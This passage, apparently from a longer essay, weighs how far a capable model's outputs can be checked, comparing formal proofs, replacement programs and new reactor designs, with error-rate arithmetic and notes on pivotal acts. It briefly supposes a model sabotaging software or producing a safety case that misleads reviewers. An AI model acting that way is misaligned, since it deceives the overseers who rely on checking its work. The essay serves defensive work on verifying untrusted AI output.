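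*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that an AI that only proves theorems might be much easier to build safely, and that he would switch to that research at once if a machine-readable proof could save the world. The post instead suggests using proofs to earn over $100 billion, then spending the money on an international effort to stop dangerous AI research. Most of that plan depends on politics, which proofs can't settle.

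### Breaking the task into parts

People can also ask for parts small enough to understand. For example, a model could rewrite a program in many small steps, each with a proof that the program still behaves as before. Users would then see exactly where the behaviour changes, but they would have to ask for each improvement separately.

Small error rates add up when a design has many parts. In the routine case, 0.6% of accepted artefacts are bad, so a design with 100 independent accepted parts has a 44% chance of containing at least one bad part. That chance stays below 1% only if at most about one accepted part in 10,000 is bad. Parts that are each sound may also fail when combined.

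One entry in Armstrong's contest applied the idea to questions. When the oracle's answer stays hidden, a person answers the same question, consulting the oracle on smaller questions, and the oracle gets a higher reward the closer its answer is to the person's. The entrant acknowledged that this doesn't guarantee what the trained model would actually optimize for.

This method rules out any design that doesn't divide into parts people can understand. It would have excluded the AI-designed radio chips from Princeton, for example.

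### A theorem, a program and a reactor

The conditions give very different results for three things that someone might ask a model to produce.

| Condition | Open theorem | Replacement program | New kind of reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick certificate | Formal proof | Proofs for some parts, tests for the rest | None for the whole plant |
| Clear requirement | Yes, if experts have vetted the definitions | Mostly what the old program does | Only in part |
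| Failures early and reversible | Usually | Usually, except for leaks and lost data | Not always |
| No effect on the checker | Yes, with an inert proof file | Yes, with good isolation | The written safety case may mislead reviewers |

An open theorem is the best case for checking, even though most attempts to prove it will fail. Suppose that only 1% of a model's proofs are good, and that a kernel accepts 95% of those and one bad proof in a million. About one accepted proof in 10,000 would then be bad, assuming nobody is attacking the kernel.

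The user may still not learn much. According to *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), a report on the Chinese science news site 科学网, the written version of the Riemann proof is over 250,000 pages long. Alpöge left it unpublished for that reason and released only the code and a four-page note. At ten pages an hour, reading it would take more than 12 work-years. The report adds that the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. The institute's prize rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and wide acceptance.

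A replacement program is closer to the routine case. Its users can try it on a small share of the work and switch back to the old version if something breaks. They should first run it in isolation, because testing software means running it, and some of the damage it could do is permanent. If they have reason to fear sabotage, passing the old tests isn't enough. They could deny the program network access, which would disable some features, or ask for proofs about its most sensitive parts, which would take longer.

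A new kind of reactor does badly on most of the conditions. Suppose that half of a model's designs are good, reviewers accept 95% of the good ones, checking each design uses up a fifth of the value of a good one, and a bad design does 100 times as much harm as a good one does good. Under the rule, reviewers must then pass fewer than about one bad design in 180. To show with 95% confidence that they are this reliable, they would have to review around 545 bad designs and catch every one. A single review can take years, so nobody could run such a test.

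The model could still help in narrower ways. Engineers could have it choose among their own designs, write a simulator that they compare with existing simulators, or prove that the shutdown software meets its specification. But they would have to do most of the inventing themselves and build up to full scale through staged experiments. Regulators would have to review the finished design much as they do now.
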